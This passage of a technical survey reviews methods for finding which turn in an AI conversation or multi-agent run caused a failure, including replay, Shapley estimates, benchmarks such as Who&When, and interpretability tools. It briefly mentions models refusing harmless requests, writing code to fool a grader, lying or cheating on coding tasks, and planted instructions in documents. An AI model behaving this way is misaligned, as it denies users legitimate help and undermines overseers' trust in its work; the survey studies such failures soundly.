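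The third condition is that every combination gives a clear result. A program with half a change missing often won't compile, and Zeller's extended method treats such tests as unresolved. A model, however, will usually answer even an incoherent conversation. If an investigator removes U4 but keeps a reply at A4 that begins "Yes, two of them", the model will still write an A8, and nothing will mark the result as suspect. Zeller recommends keeping related changes together, which here would mean adding or removing a question and its answer as a pair.

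Chance makes the search less reliable. Suppose each of the seven tests is a single replay that fails with probability 0.8 if both culprits are present and 0.1 otherwise. All seven tests then give the right result only about a third of the time, and one wrong result can send the search into the wrong half. Replaying each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance of seven correct results to about 81 percent, but requires 35 replays.

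Several groups now apply ddmin, a later version of the algorithm, to text for language models. It returns a set that no longer produces the behaviour if any single element is removed. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses ddmin to shorten descriptions of an agent's skills, and also lists monotony as a requirement. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to isolate the wording that makes a model refuse a harmless request.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used ddmin on a prompt's worked examples, which showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six open models at two temperatures, the search removed an average of 65.3 percent of the characters without changing the formulas. To guard against chance, the search accepted a shortened prompt only if it gave the right formulas twice, and treated inconsistent results as unresolved.

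When the failure doesn't occur on every replay, requiring it twice in a row can make the search keep turns it could have dropped. At a failure rate of 0.8, this would happen often, because a set that contains the turns responsible produces the failure twice in a row only 64 percent of the time. A dropped passage may still have influenced the model. If two examples each demonstrate the same format, ddmin can delete either one, just as it would drop one of the two faulty summaries.

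### Random subsets and random orders

A different approach is to remove many turns at random and estimate all the effects at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for the sentences of a document that a model has used to answer a question. (Their Shah is not the one who wrote *Causal Agent Replay*.) The method works as follows:

1. keep each sentence with probability one half and remove the others;
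2. compute the probability p that the model gives to its original answer when it sees only the sentences that remain;
3. repeat this for a few dozen random subsets;
4. fit a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) by adding up a weight for each remaining sentence, using a technique that pushes small weights to zero.

In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a document with 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. The number of subsets needed grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k the number that matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same kind of fit, also on the grounds that a model often relies on only a few parts of its context. That may be less true of conversations, since Li and colleagues found several influential replies in many of theirs. Each subset also takes more computation to test in a conversation, because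 an investigator who regenerates replies gets only one success or failure per replay, while ContextCite gets an exact probability from one pass through the model.

For the second dinner conversation, an ordinary linear fit to all four combinations gives A3 and A6 equal weights, so it identifies both turns. But it predicts failure rates of 91 percent with both as recorded, 62 percent with one and 21 percent with neither, while the true rates are 80, 80 and 10 percent. A developer who trusted the fit would expect correcting one summary to help, but the failure rate would stay at 80 percent.

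More repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose the conversation contains five faulty summaries, any one of which is enough to cause the failure. Each one affects the result only when the other four are left out, which happens in one subset in 16. Each summary's average effect is 0.7/16, or about 0.04, and the fit may round its weight down to zero. Its Shapley value would be 0.14. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random subsets to check the predictions, which could reveal the error here.

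Their method can also miss indirect effects. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." from a document that gives the year of birth, the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the model could work out the age from its own first sentence. A frozen continuation misses the effect of A3 in the same way when A4 repeats the plan. In a test with instructions planted in a document, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. That is a good result for a single strong cause, but the test didn't cover combinations.

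Shah estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the recorded steps instead of random subsets. For each order, the method restores the steps one at a time and measures the failure rate after each. It then repeats the process with the order reversed, which cancels some of the chance variation. Shah doesn't stop early in an order to save work, as some versions of this technique do, because that could skip an important late step. Shah also measures a subset's failure rate again each time it comes up, because reusing the first estimate would make the results look more certain than they are.

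With 20 turns, each order has 21 subsets, including the empty one. Running 50 orders with 20 replays per subset takes 21,000 replays and estimates a value like A3's 0.35 to within about 0.1. Running 1,000 orders with one replay per subset takes the same number of replays and estimates it to within about 0.04. Extra orders help more than extra replays of the same subset because most of the variation comes from where A3 falls in the order.

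A3's contribution depends on whether the other turn is already back in place, and the average doesn't show this. An investigator who keeps the individual contributions can group them by which turns were already in place and estimate the interaction without running more replays.

### Searching for the smallest edit

An investigator can also look for the smallest change that stops the failure. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) do this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* for single prompts that lead to toxic, politically slanted or negative text. Their algorithm replaces one word or sentence at a time with underscores, generates several outputs and scores them with a separate classifier. If hiding one element brings the score below a threshold, that element is an explanation. It then tries combinations of the remaining elements, smallest first, starting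 with the elements that lowered the score most when hidden alone. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

In the first dinner conversation, this search would return A3 and U5 as two separate explanations, because changing either one prevents the failure. In the second, no single change works, so the search would test pairs and find that A3 and A6 have to change together. Delta debugging looks for the smallest set of turns that produces the failure, while Goethals and colleagues look for the smallest set whose removal prevents it. Running both searches would distinguish the two conversations. If the smallest set that produces the failure has two turns and changing either one prevents it, the turns work together. If one turn is enough to produce the failure but preventing it takes two changes, the turns are substitutes.

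The search is slow in the cases that most need it, such as the second conversation, where the single-turn scores don't help choose which pair to try first. With 20 suspect turns there are 190 pairs, and the search will on average go through about half of them before it reaches the right one. With ten replays per pair and a threshold of 0.5, about one of the other 189 pairs would also fall below the threshold by luck if the search tried them all. A second set of replays for each pair that falls below the threshold would catch most of these false positives.

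The experiments with real models used ten outputs per test, or 100 for toxicity. Explanations for political slant and toxicity averaged between 1.04 and 1.15 words. For negative or positive sentiment, where the elements were whole sentences, they averaged about 2.2 sentences. Goethals and colleagues don't claim that larger combinations are rare, and these averages couldn't show that, because the search tries small sets first and then stops. With one of the two models, every toxicity search reached the limit of five explanations.

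### Credit for single messages in training

Developers who train models on whole conversations have a similar problem. They have one score for the conversation and want to know which messages deserve credit. Two methods use replays to find out.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang et al., 2026) trains a model on role-played social situations, such as selling furniture with a missing handle. To value a subset of the model's messages, it keeps only those messages and the partner's replies to them, has the model and a simulated partner continue to the end twice, and averages the scores. It then uses a weighted linear fit to approximate Shapley values from the values of many subsets. Because the simulated partner is also a model, it can respond to the changed conversation, unlike a recorded user.

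For a dialogue with 16 messages, Feng and colleagues say the method tests 98 of the 65,536 possible subsets, with two continuations for each subset tested. But their formula, 12n + 2 for n messages, gives 194 subsets for 16 messages and 98 for eight.

On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goal, compared with 6.68 for a model trained with credit that a language model assigned by reading the dialogue. Using only the continuations gave 6.89, and using only the Shapley step gave 6.96. The result for the Shapley step alone is hard to interpret because, as Feng and colleagues describe it, every subset gets the score of the original conversation, which would leave no differences for the Shapley step to divide.

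These results show that the credit is useful for training, but not that the high-scoring messages caused the good outcomes. Feng and colleagues never test the method on a dialogue with a known cause. Five people compared the two ways of assigning credit and found SAVOIR's fairer in 67.1 percent of comparisons and the other method's fairer in 15.7 percent. But they judged by reading the dialogues, so their preference shows only that the scores look plausible.

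The final scores also lose information that an investigator would need. In one example, a woman negotiates for time to finish a video game, and her four messages have values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. Feng and colleagues rescale these to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last message helped a little but scores 0, as would a message that ruined the conversation. Even if no message in a dialogue mattered much, one would still score 10.

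Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, use something closer to resampling. Their method, C3, trains two cooperating agents, one that writes a short plan and one that writes the solution. It freezes everything before a message, draws several alternatives from the same model and lets the work continue from each. An alternative's credit is

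credit = (its average final score) − (average final score of the other alternatives)

With one small model, C3 raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems to 82.8 percent, while a method that gives every message in an episode the same credit reached 74.5 percent. With an even smaller model, C3 reached 63.6 percent and the other method reached 64.7 percent.

Chen and colleagues also compared the credit assigned to individual messages with a target they estimated from replays. The rank correlation was only about 0.27, though this was higher than for the rival methods. When they replaced the replays from a frozen context with complete new episodes, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 86.5 percent, but the correlation fell only from 0.273 to 0.258. More accurate credit for individual messages may therefore explain little of the gain in accuracy. Training can tolerate a lot of error in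 single scores because errors tend to cancel over thousands of examples, but someone investigating one failed conversation can't rely on that.

C3's episodes contain only two messages, so they also can't show how the method would perform in a long conversation. It would have trouble with the second dinner conversation because it changes one message at a time. It would draw alternatives to A6 with the faulty A3 still in the context, so all of them would fail at the same rate and the method would assign A6 no blame.

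## Tests where the faulty turn is known or labelled

A successful repair at A3 doesn't prove that a method identified the faulty turn, since changing another turn might have worked too. To measure how often a method identifies the faulty turn, researchers need failures whose cause they already know.

Some researchers plant an error in a run that was going well and record where they put it, though planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Others ask people to read failed runs and mark the step responsible. These labels identify natural mistakes, but they are opinions about the cause.

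### Planting errors in successful runs

*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed agent runs. Its creators took successful runs, put an error into one step of each, and kept only the runs that then failed. The steps before the error came from a run that had succeeded, so the failure is unlikely to have begun earlier.

Some of the labels can still be wrong by chance. Suppose a successful run would fail 20 percent of the time if resumed from the middle with nothing changed. A harmless error planted there would then pass the filter just as often and be wrongly labelled as the cause of the failure. Replaying the successful runs unedited would show how common this is.

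Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Before testing methods on Who&When Pro, *BLADE* (2026) removes leftover information from the benchmark's construction that reveals where the errors are. The planted text may still stand out from the text around it. A method that learned to spot such text would do well on the benchmark but might miss a faulty summary that the assistant wrote itself.

### Finding the exchange that the assistant misread

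*Where Did We Go Wrong?* plants errors in conversations. Its method, Loci, looks for the exchange in which the assistant misunderstood the user. Loci doesn't replay anything, but it needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of what the assistant concluded from each exchange.

Suppose a user is looking for a flight. The assistant notes that it should be direct, leave before 6 p.m. and cost less than $300, but the user had said "not before 6 p.m." The assistant offers flight A, the only one that fits all three notes, and the user rejects it. Four other flights are available.

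| Flight | Direct | Before 6 p.m. | Under $300 | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | no | yes | 9 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 9 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 9 |
| E | no | no | yes | 1 |

Each flight implies a different explanation of the rejection. If the user wants B, only the note about the time is wrong. If the user wants E, two notes are wrong, which is less likely. Loci computes a weight for each flight by multiplying one factor per note. The factor is ρ if the flight fits the note and (1 − ρ) × q if it doesn't, where ρ is the assumed reliability of a note and q is how well a misreading would explain the mismatch. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, flights B, C and D each get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and E gets one ninth of that, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

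If all the flights were equally likely at the start, dividing each weight by the total gives b(x), the probability that the user wants flight x. The score of note i is the probability that it rules out what the user wants:

c(i) = sum of b(x) over every option x that note i rules out

The note about the time rules out B, C and E, so its score is 19/28, or 0.68. The note about direct flights scores 10/28, or 0.36, and the note about the price scores 0. The scores can add up to more than 1 because several notes can be wrong at once.

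Loci doesn't need a replay because the cause can be deduced here. Once a note rules out the flight the user wants, every later offer consistent with the note must be wrong.

The main test with planted errors used 20 Questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. The researchers planted a misreading by applying the user's answer to a different question. When half the exchanges had a planted error, Loci's top-ranked exchange was a misreading in 74.4 percent of failed games. A simpler method, which counts how many options would become possible again without a given note, was correct in 62.8 percent. At low error rates, the two methods did about equally well.

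These percentages look better than they are, because the failed games with the highest error rate contained 2.7 misreadings on average, and finding any one of them counted as a success. In a similar test on booking dialogues, such as a search for a cheap hotel in the east of a city, Loci was right 75.8 percent of the time, but even a random ranking was right 52.8 percent.

In a second version of the game, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked its own questions, played the user and made its own mistakes. Nobody knew for certain where these mistakes were, so the researchers counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses that followed the first wrong guess. Across four topics, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer of these than the best competing method.

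Part of the reduction in cost came from Loci dropping notes with high scores, asking the user only about doubtful ones and keeping the rest, while the competing methods always asked. When Loci also had to ask every time, its cost was still 35 to 50 percent lower than theirs. Under the same rule, its cost was 41.1 percent lower than that of using Llama's own guesses about which exchanges it had misread.

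Loci would not find the fault at A3 in the dinner conversation, because a summary that leaves out the allergy doesn't rule out any sauce and so scores zero. But if the assistant took "something like pesto" at U5 to mean a sauce with nuts, that reading would rule out every safe sauce and could score high. Loci also assumes that the user's wishes stay the same, and listing every possible wish is much harder for a dinner menu than for flights.

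### What the labels in Who&When mean

Most of the research on labelled failures uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. In each run, a team of AI agents works on a task with a checkable answer, such as finding a fact on the web. Automatically designed teams produced 126 of the runs, averaging about nine steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average about 52 steps.

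Each label marks what the dataset calls the decisive error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write the definition as a formula, which looks like this in terms of the outcome score Y:

step t is decisive if Y = 1 after someone corrects step t and the run continues from there

A run can have several decisive errors, so the label goes to the earliest one.

The annotators only read the logs and did not replay the runs as the definition describes. Each label is therefore a prediction that correcting a step would have rescued the run, which nobody has tested by replaying it. Several people reviewed each run separately and then discussed their differences. According to Ma and colleagues, the annotators were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and initially disagreed about 20 percent of the time.

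Checking the labels now would be difficult because the logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved states needed to resume a run from the middle. Ma and colleagues had to generate new failures on the same tasks before they could run replays.

### Scores on Who&When

The earliest methods gave a language model the log and asked it to identify the decisive step. The model found the labelled step in 13.49 percent of the short runs and 5.17 percent of the long ones when it got the whole log in one prompt. Picking a step at random would have done better on the short runs. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the long runs from 6 to 24 percent by numbering the steps and repeating the annotators' instructions in the prompt, so the early scores were low partly because of the prompts.

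Later methods give the model more structure. CHIEF, the method of Wang and colleagues, divides a log into subtasks and maps which steps used information from which others. It then writes a standard for each subtask and works backwards from the failure to the first step that violated a standard, ignoring errors that the agents later corrected. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also maps dependencies, then has a model estimate how much the answer would improve if certain steps had been right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which traces how an error spreads and looks separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing.

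The table compares these with two methods that use replays. FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for steps that occur more often in failed runs. AgenTracer is a model trained on the results of replays.

| Method | Model sees the task's correct answer | Long runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | 4.20% | 19.10% |
| Whole log in one prompt | yes | 5.17% | 13.49% |
| AgenTracer | yes | 20.70% | 42.90% |
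| FAMAS | yes | 41.38% | 23.81% |
| CHIEF | yes | 29.31% | 52.00% |
| CHIEF | no | 29.31% | 45.60% |
| DCFA, best model for each subset | yes | 24.14% | 53.17% |
| EMFA | no | 32.76% | 50.00% |

The differences between the newest methods are small. EMFA got only two more of the 58 long runs right than CHIEF did, and with so few runs, its score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. EMFA's scores also vary with the underlying language model. The table gives its results with GPT-4o. With three other models, it scored about 25 to 29 percent on the long runs and about 40 percent on the short ones.

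FAMAS, which reran the tasks, scored best on the long runs. It used about 430,000 tokens per long run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. It did much worse on the short runs, perhaps because they have fewer steps to compare. Its results are correlations, so a step that appears mostly in failed runs may be a symptom of the failure, such as an apology for not finding a file.

Doubtful labels limit how high any score can go. In the 29 runs that Ma and colleagues re-examined, GPT-5 agreed with 53 percent of the labels they considered clear and only 7 percent of those they considered uncertain. GPT-4o's figures were 44 and 24 percent. The samples are small, but they suggest that some of the apparent errors on this benchmark are reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

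### Rerunning a failure to test a suspect

AgenTracer uses replays mainly to prepare training data. Its developers changed steps in recorded runs, reran them to see how the outcome changed, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the results. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Broke the System?* that such replays give unstable answers, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents work together. But those changes are part of the step's effect, so the instability is only a reason to repeat each replay.

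AgenTracer's results also vary between tests. When Xia and colleagues ran the method with four other models, it found the labelled step in 2 to 12 percent of short runs, depending on the model and the prompt. In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the comparable figure was 37 percent.

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, replays the failure it is trying to explain. In the teams of agents they studied, a coordinator makes a plan and sends instructions to the other agents. If the plan fails, the coordinator often makes a new one, so DoVer first splits the log wherever a new plan begins. For each part, a language model picks a suspect step and rewrites the coordinator's plan or instruction at that point. The team then runs from the saved state to the end three times.

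The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents followed the change in at least two runs but got hardly any closer to the answer. If they didn't follow it, the test is usually inconclusive.

| Source of the tasks | Changes tested | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
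| Who&When, mixed tasks from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The remaining changes brought the agents closer to the answer, but the agents still did not solve the task often enough. A different team of agents, working on school mathematics problems, succeeded in 49 percent of replays.

One suspicion, that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, was refuted. The agent had already opened the file, and when DoVer told it to open the file, it did so again and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues later gave it a way to jump to the bottom and fixed how it read PDF files. DoVer could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

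A refuted suspicion can still be correct, because the run will fail anyway if the agents make a second mistake after the changed step. Similarly, correcting A3 alone doesn't help when the recorded A6 also leaves out the allergy.

A suspicion could also be validated by luck. If every replay in the Who&When tests had the same 17.6 percent chance of success, at least two out of three replays would succeed about 8 percent of the time. The actual figure was about 16 percent, so some changed runs must succeed much more reliably than others. Either the changes fixed those runs or their tasks were easy to get right on another try.

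Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which the model criticizes and revises its finished answer. Neither method fixed any of the 26 failed GAIA runs, so revising the answer at the end wasn't enough. Replaying each run from the same step without DoVer's edit would be a fairer comparison.

*REFLECT* replaces the suspect step with a patch designed for the suspected error and reruns the task. If the rerun succeeds, it then compares the two runs to reconsider which step to blame. This could help when the patch worked for a reason other than fixing the suspected error. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same auditor model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool use.

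### Several steps can fit the definition

Xia and colleagues describe a run that illustrates how hard it can be to choose one decisive error. A user asked for an estimate, based on Wikipedia, of the earnings from collecting bottles. An agent with expertise in recycling tried several times to find the price of a bottle there and failed. A second agent, assigned to validate the result, used an assumed price instead. It later said that somebody should check Wikipedia again, but the final answer was still based on the assumed price.

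Xia and colleagues give the assumed price as the earliest decisive error. But the first agent's failed search for the real price came earlier, and correcting it would probably have rescued the run too, because nobody would then have needed to assume a price. To choose the assumption, an annotator has to judge that the failed search was a limitation or bad luck while the assumption was a mistake, which can't be settled by replaying the run.

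The point of commitment, the latest step at which a redraw still changes the chance of failure, would probably be later than either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator redraws the validating agent's message about Wikipedia ten times, and in three of the new versions the agent looks up the price and corrects the estimate. The failure rate falls from 100 to 70 percent, so the point of commitment can't be earlier than that message. The two measures can therefore lead to different repairs, since the decisive error suggests a rule against assumed prices, while the point of commitment suggests a rule that agents must finish a check before they answer.

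*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often experts choose the same steps. Three hired experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, read 289 failed runs. Each expert worked alone, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done.

| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
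|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, because experts disagree about what makes a good strategy. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it could just as well start by writing code.

The experts' disagreement is good evidence against treating one person's label as the truth, but it doesn't show that the causes themselves are uncertain. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody reran the tasks with those steps corrected. Two experts can disagree about whether starting with code was a mistake and still agree that a web search would have made the run succeed. The annotators of Who&When had to choose a single step, and they disagreed less often.

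In and colleagues also argue that language models do better at this task than Who&When suggests. They ran each model three times on a log, ranked the steps by how often it chose them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs from the hand-designed team, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the rest, where random rankings scored 0.31. So the model often noticed the same problems as the experts. But no one tested the experts' choices either, so these scores don't measure how often the model found the cause.

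### Why choose the earliest decisive error?

The best reason to choose the earliest decisive error is that correcting it also prevents any later mistakes that happened only because of it. The rule also gives every run a single answer, which makes methods easy to compare. A developer with one hour to debug a failed run would probably rather have one good place to start than a list of ten.

The rule depends on what counts as a correction, though. Almost any run would succeed if someone replaced its first step with the right answer to the task. The earliest decisive error would then almost always be the first step, which is useless to a developer. To avoid this, annotators have to consider only steps that were already wrong and repair them no more than necessary. People may reasonably disagree about which steps were wrong and how much repair they needed.

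Some failures have no decisive error under the original definition, because no single correction would fix them. For these, *DCFA* chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In its example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete information about the programming language at step 8, and another passed it on at step 9 without checking. At step 12, a third agent invented a solution from that information. Wang, Wang and colleagues blame step 12, because they judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fixed the answer.

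That judgement came from a language model, which predicted the effect of each correction instead of running it. DCFA also favours later steps in some cases, because it corrects the steps in order from the start and measures how much each new correction improves the predicted answer. In the dinner with two faulty summaries, only the second correction would help, so A6 would get all the blame, whereas a Shapley value would split it equally.

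The definition also assumes that correcting a turn always has the same outcome, but replays of the same correction can end differently. If correcting A3 gives a safe sauce in 80 percent of replays, someone who ran only one would have an 80 percent chance of calling A3 decisive. A label based on replays would therefore need a minimum success rate, and the success rate without the correction for comparison.

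Benchmarks can at least make their scoring less strict. *DeFA* (2026) accepts more than one error position in a run and also reports how often a method comes within one or three steps of an accepted position. Counting near misses is sensible for a log with a hundred steps, where a near miss still saves a developer a lot of reading. It would mean little for the dinner conversation, where three messages on either side of a position cover nearly half of the 16 messages.

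### What agent runs can show about ordinary dialogue

Agent runs are easier to replay than ordinary conversations. Their tasks have answers that a program or a person can check, and usually only software takes part after the first request. When DoVer changes an instruction, the agent that receives it can respond to the new version, unlike the recorded user in the dinner conversation.

Some findings probably carry over. Readers of a transcript tend to blame the place where a mistake becomes visible. Xia and colleagues found that methods often wrongly blamed agents that work late in a run, such as those that verify results. They suggest this happens because earlier mistakes first show up there. Methods also do worse on longer logs. *DCFA* reports that earlier methods found the labelled step in about 15 percent of logs with ten steps and in almost none with close to a hundred.

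Other findings may not apply to ordinary conversations. Many of DoVer's inconclusive cases came from missing tools, which can't explain why an assistant forgot a user's allergy. The agents in these tests also aim for one correct answer, while a user in a conversation may change their mind, tolerate a mistake or point it out. None of the tests includes a person who reads a changed reply and answers it. Loci comes closest to ordinary dialogue, but its users are simulated and have a fixed goal.

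Researchers could plant errors in ordinary conversations too. They could take dinner conversations that ended safely, remove the allergy from the assistant's summary, and regenerate everything after it with a simulated user. Unedited replays from the same point would show how often the conversations fail anyway. If 5 percent of the unedited replays failed and 60 percent of the edited ones did, researchers would know where the fault was and how much it mattered, at least for that simulated user. They could then give the failed transcripts to a method such as CHIEF and see how often it picks the summary as the faulty turn.

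## Predicting the cause from the text or the model's internals

Testing every assistant turn before A8 in the dinner conversation would take thousands of new replies. Predicting the results would take much less computation. Some researchers try to do this by having a language model read the transcript, and others by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. A prediction is correct if a replay would give the same result, but only some of the studies check this.

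### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of replay results for testing predictions. The system that produced it, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), gives a model thousands of recorded prompts, mostly from real users, and draws 30 replies to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question to detect the behaviour, and this question stays fixed. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, draws 30 new replies to each version and records how often the behaviour occurs.

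In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the wrong range for the function's results, for example 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, because the names "max" and "min" had misled the model.

Each of these experiments is a frozen continuation, so CHIVE measures direct effects. The 30 replies to the original prompt serve as unedited replays, which provide a proper comparison against chance.

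Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had selected each of those edits as worth trying.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the tested model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally at each token. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into labelled features.

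None of the tools improved the predictions. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor.

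The tools' outputs usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Opus could already see in the transcript, but almost never the connection between the two. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause only 0.6 percent of the time. In the dinner conversation, the output of such a tool might show that the model was representing pesto and walnuts when it wrote A8, but the investigator would still not know whether a line about the allergy in A3 would have changed the sauce.

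In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons not to read too much into this. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake, while investigators often use these tools on more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. Investigators also use the tools to find out what a model believed, which is different from finding out what would have changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They add that nobody knows how high a predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

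The experiments also provide little evidence about late failures. The transcripts in the main set were short, at most 8,000 characters each, and direct effects exclude any damage that an early mistake causes through later replies.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured effects to train models to predict whether a particular edit to their own transcript would change their behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted the effects of new edits considerably better, including edits to transcripts from a different source. Their scores were within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, a strong outside reader without this training, but not clearly higher.

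Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. In one test, the user's prompt contained a hint that could sway the answer. Training raised the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint from 59 to 68 percent, but didn't improve the smaller model's. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because their specific predictions were often wrong. So even if the assistant confidently explained the walnut sauce, its explanation would need checking too.

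Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so neither appeared to benefit from access to its own internal state.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Its authors trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, partly on CHIVE-style predictions. Over five tests, which included detecting lies and spotting cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a different model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the observer's data, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The authors take this as evidence that the observer benefits from access to its own internals.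 But both of these models also did worse than the transcript reader, which had no special training, so they may have been poor at the task.

The five tests cover whether a behaviour occurred, not which turn caused it. The closest one covers whether a user's stated opinion changed the model's moral judgement, but its question already specifies the possible cause. Someone investigating the dinner conversation would have to ask the observer about each turn separately, and nobody has tested whether its answers would match the results of replays.

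### Tracing where a claim came from

Finding where a reply's content came from is easier than finding what caused the reply. A model's *attention* weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it processes the text, so they seem useful for tracing content. But if a reply is based on an earlier summary, most of the attention may go to the summary instead of the messages it summarized.

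Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, solve this by tracing one step at a time:

1. Choose a phrase in a late reply and score every earlier sentence by the attention it receives as the model processes the phrase.
2. Give each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and select up to three turns.
3. Stop at any selected turn that a user wrote. If the assistant wrote it, trace that whole reply in the same way.
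4. If the turn is a result from a tool, go to the assistant turn that called the tool and continue from there.

In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass over the conversation gives the highest score to the turn just before, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The step-by-step trace goes back through an earlier reply about eligibility and ends at two customer messages, one giving a health reason for cancelling and the other giving the user ID that the assistant had used to look up the booking.

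Tang and colleagues measured source recall, the share of the original sources that a method finds. They tested four small open models on two collections of conversations between users and tool-using assistants. With attention averaged over the whole model, a single pass found 11 to 38 percent of the sources, and the step-by-step trace found 82 to 94 percent.

Language models produced most of the reference answers behind these figures. GPT-5.4 chose the phrases to trace, and four GPT models independently traced each phrase to its sources in the transcript. A majority vote among three of them settled most of the final answers. Three of the researchers reviewed the first model's answers for 100 phrases, and people decided the 1.1 percent of cases in which no two models agreed closely enough. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with these answers, "not with the model's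 internal causal graph".

A trace can score well without any information about what the model used. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, the step-by-step trace still found 81 percent of the sources in one collection and 77 percent in the other. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's replies in the second collection. Its attention weights aren't public, so the attention-based trace used weights from small open models run on the transcripts. Those weights show how the small models connect the passages, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 connected them. The results were similar when the small models traced replies they had written themselves.

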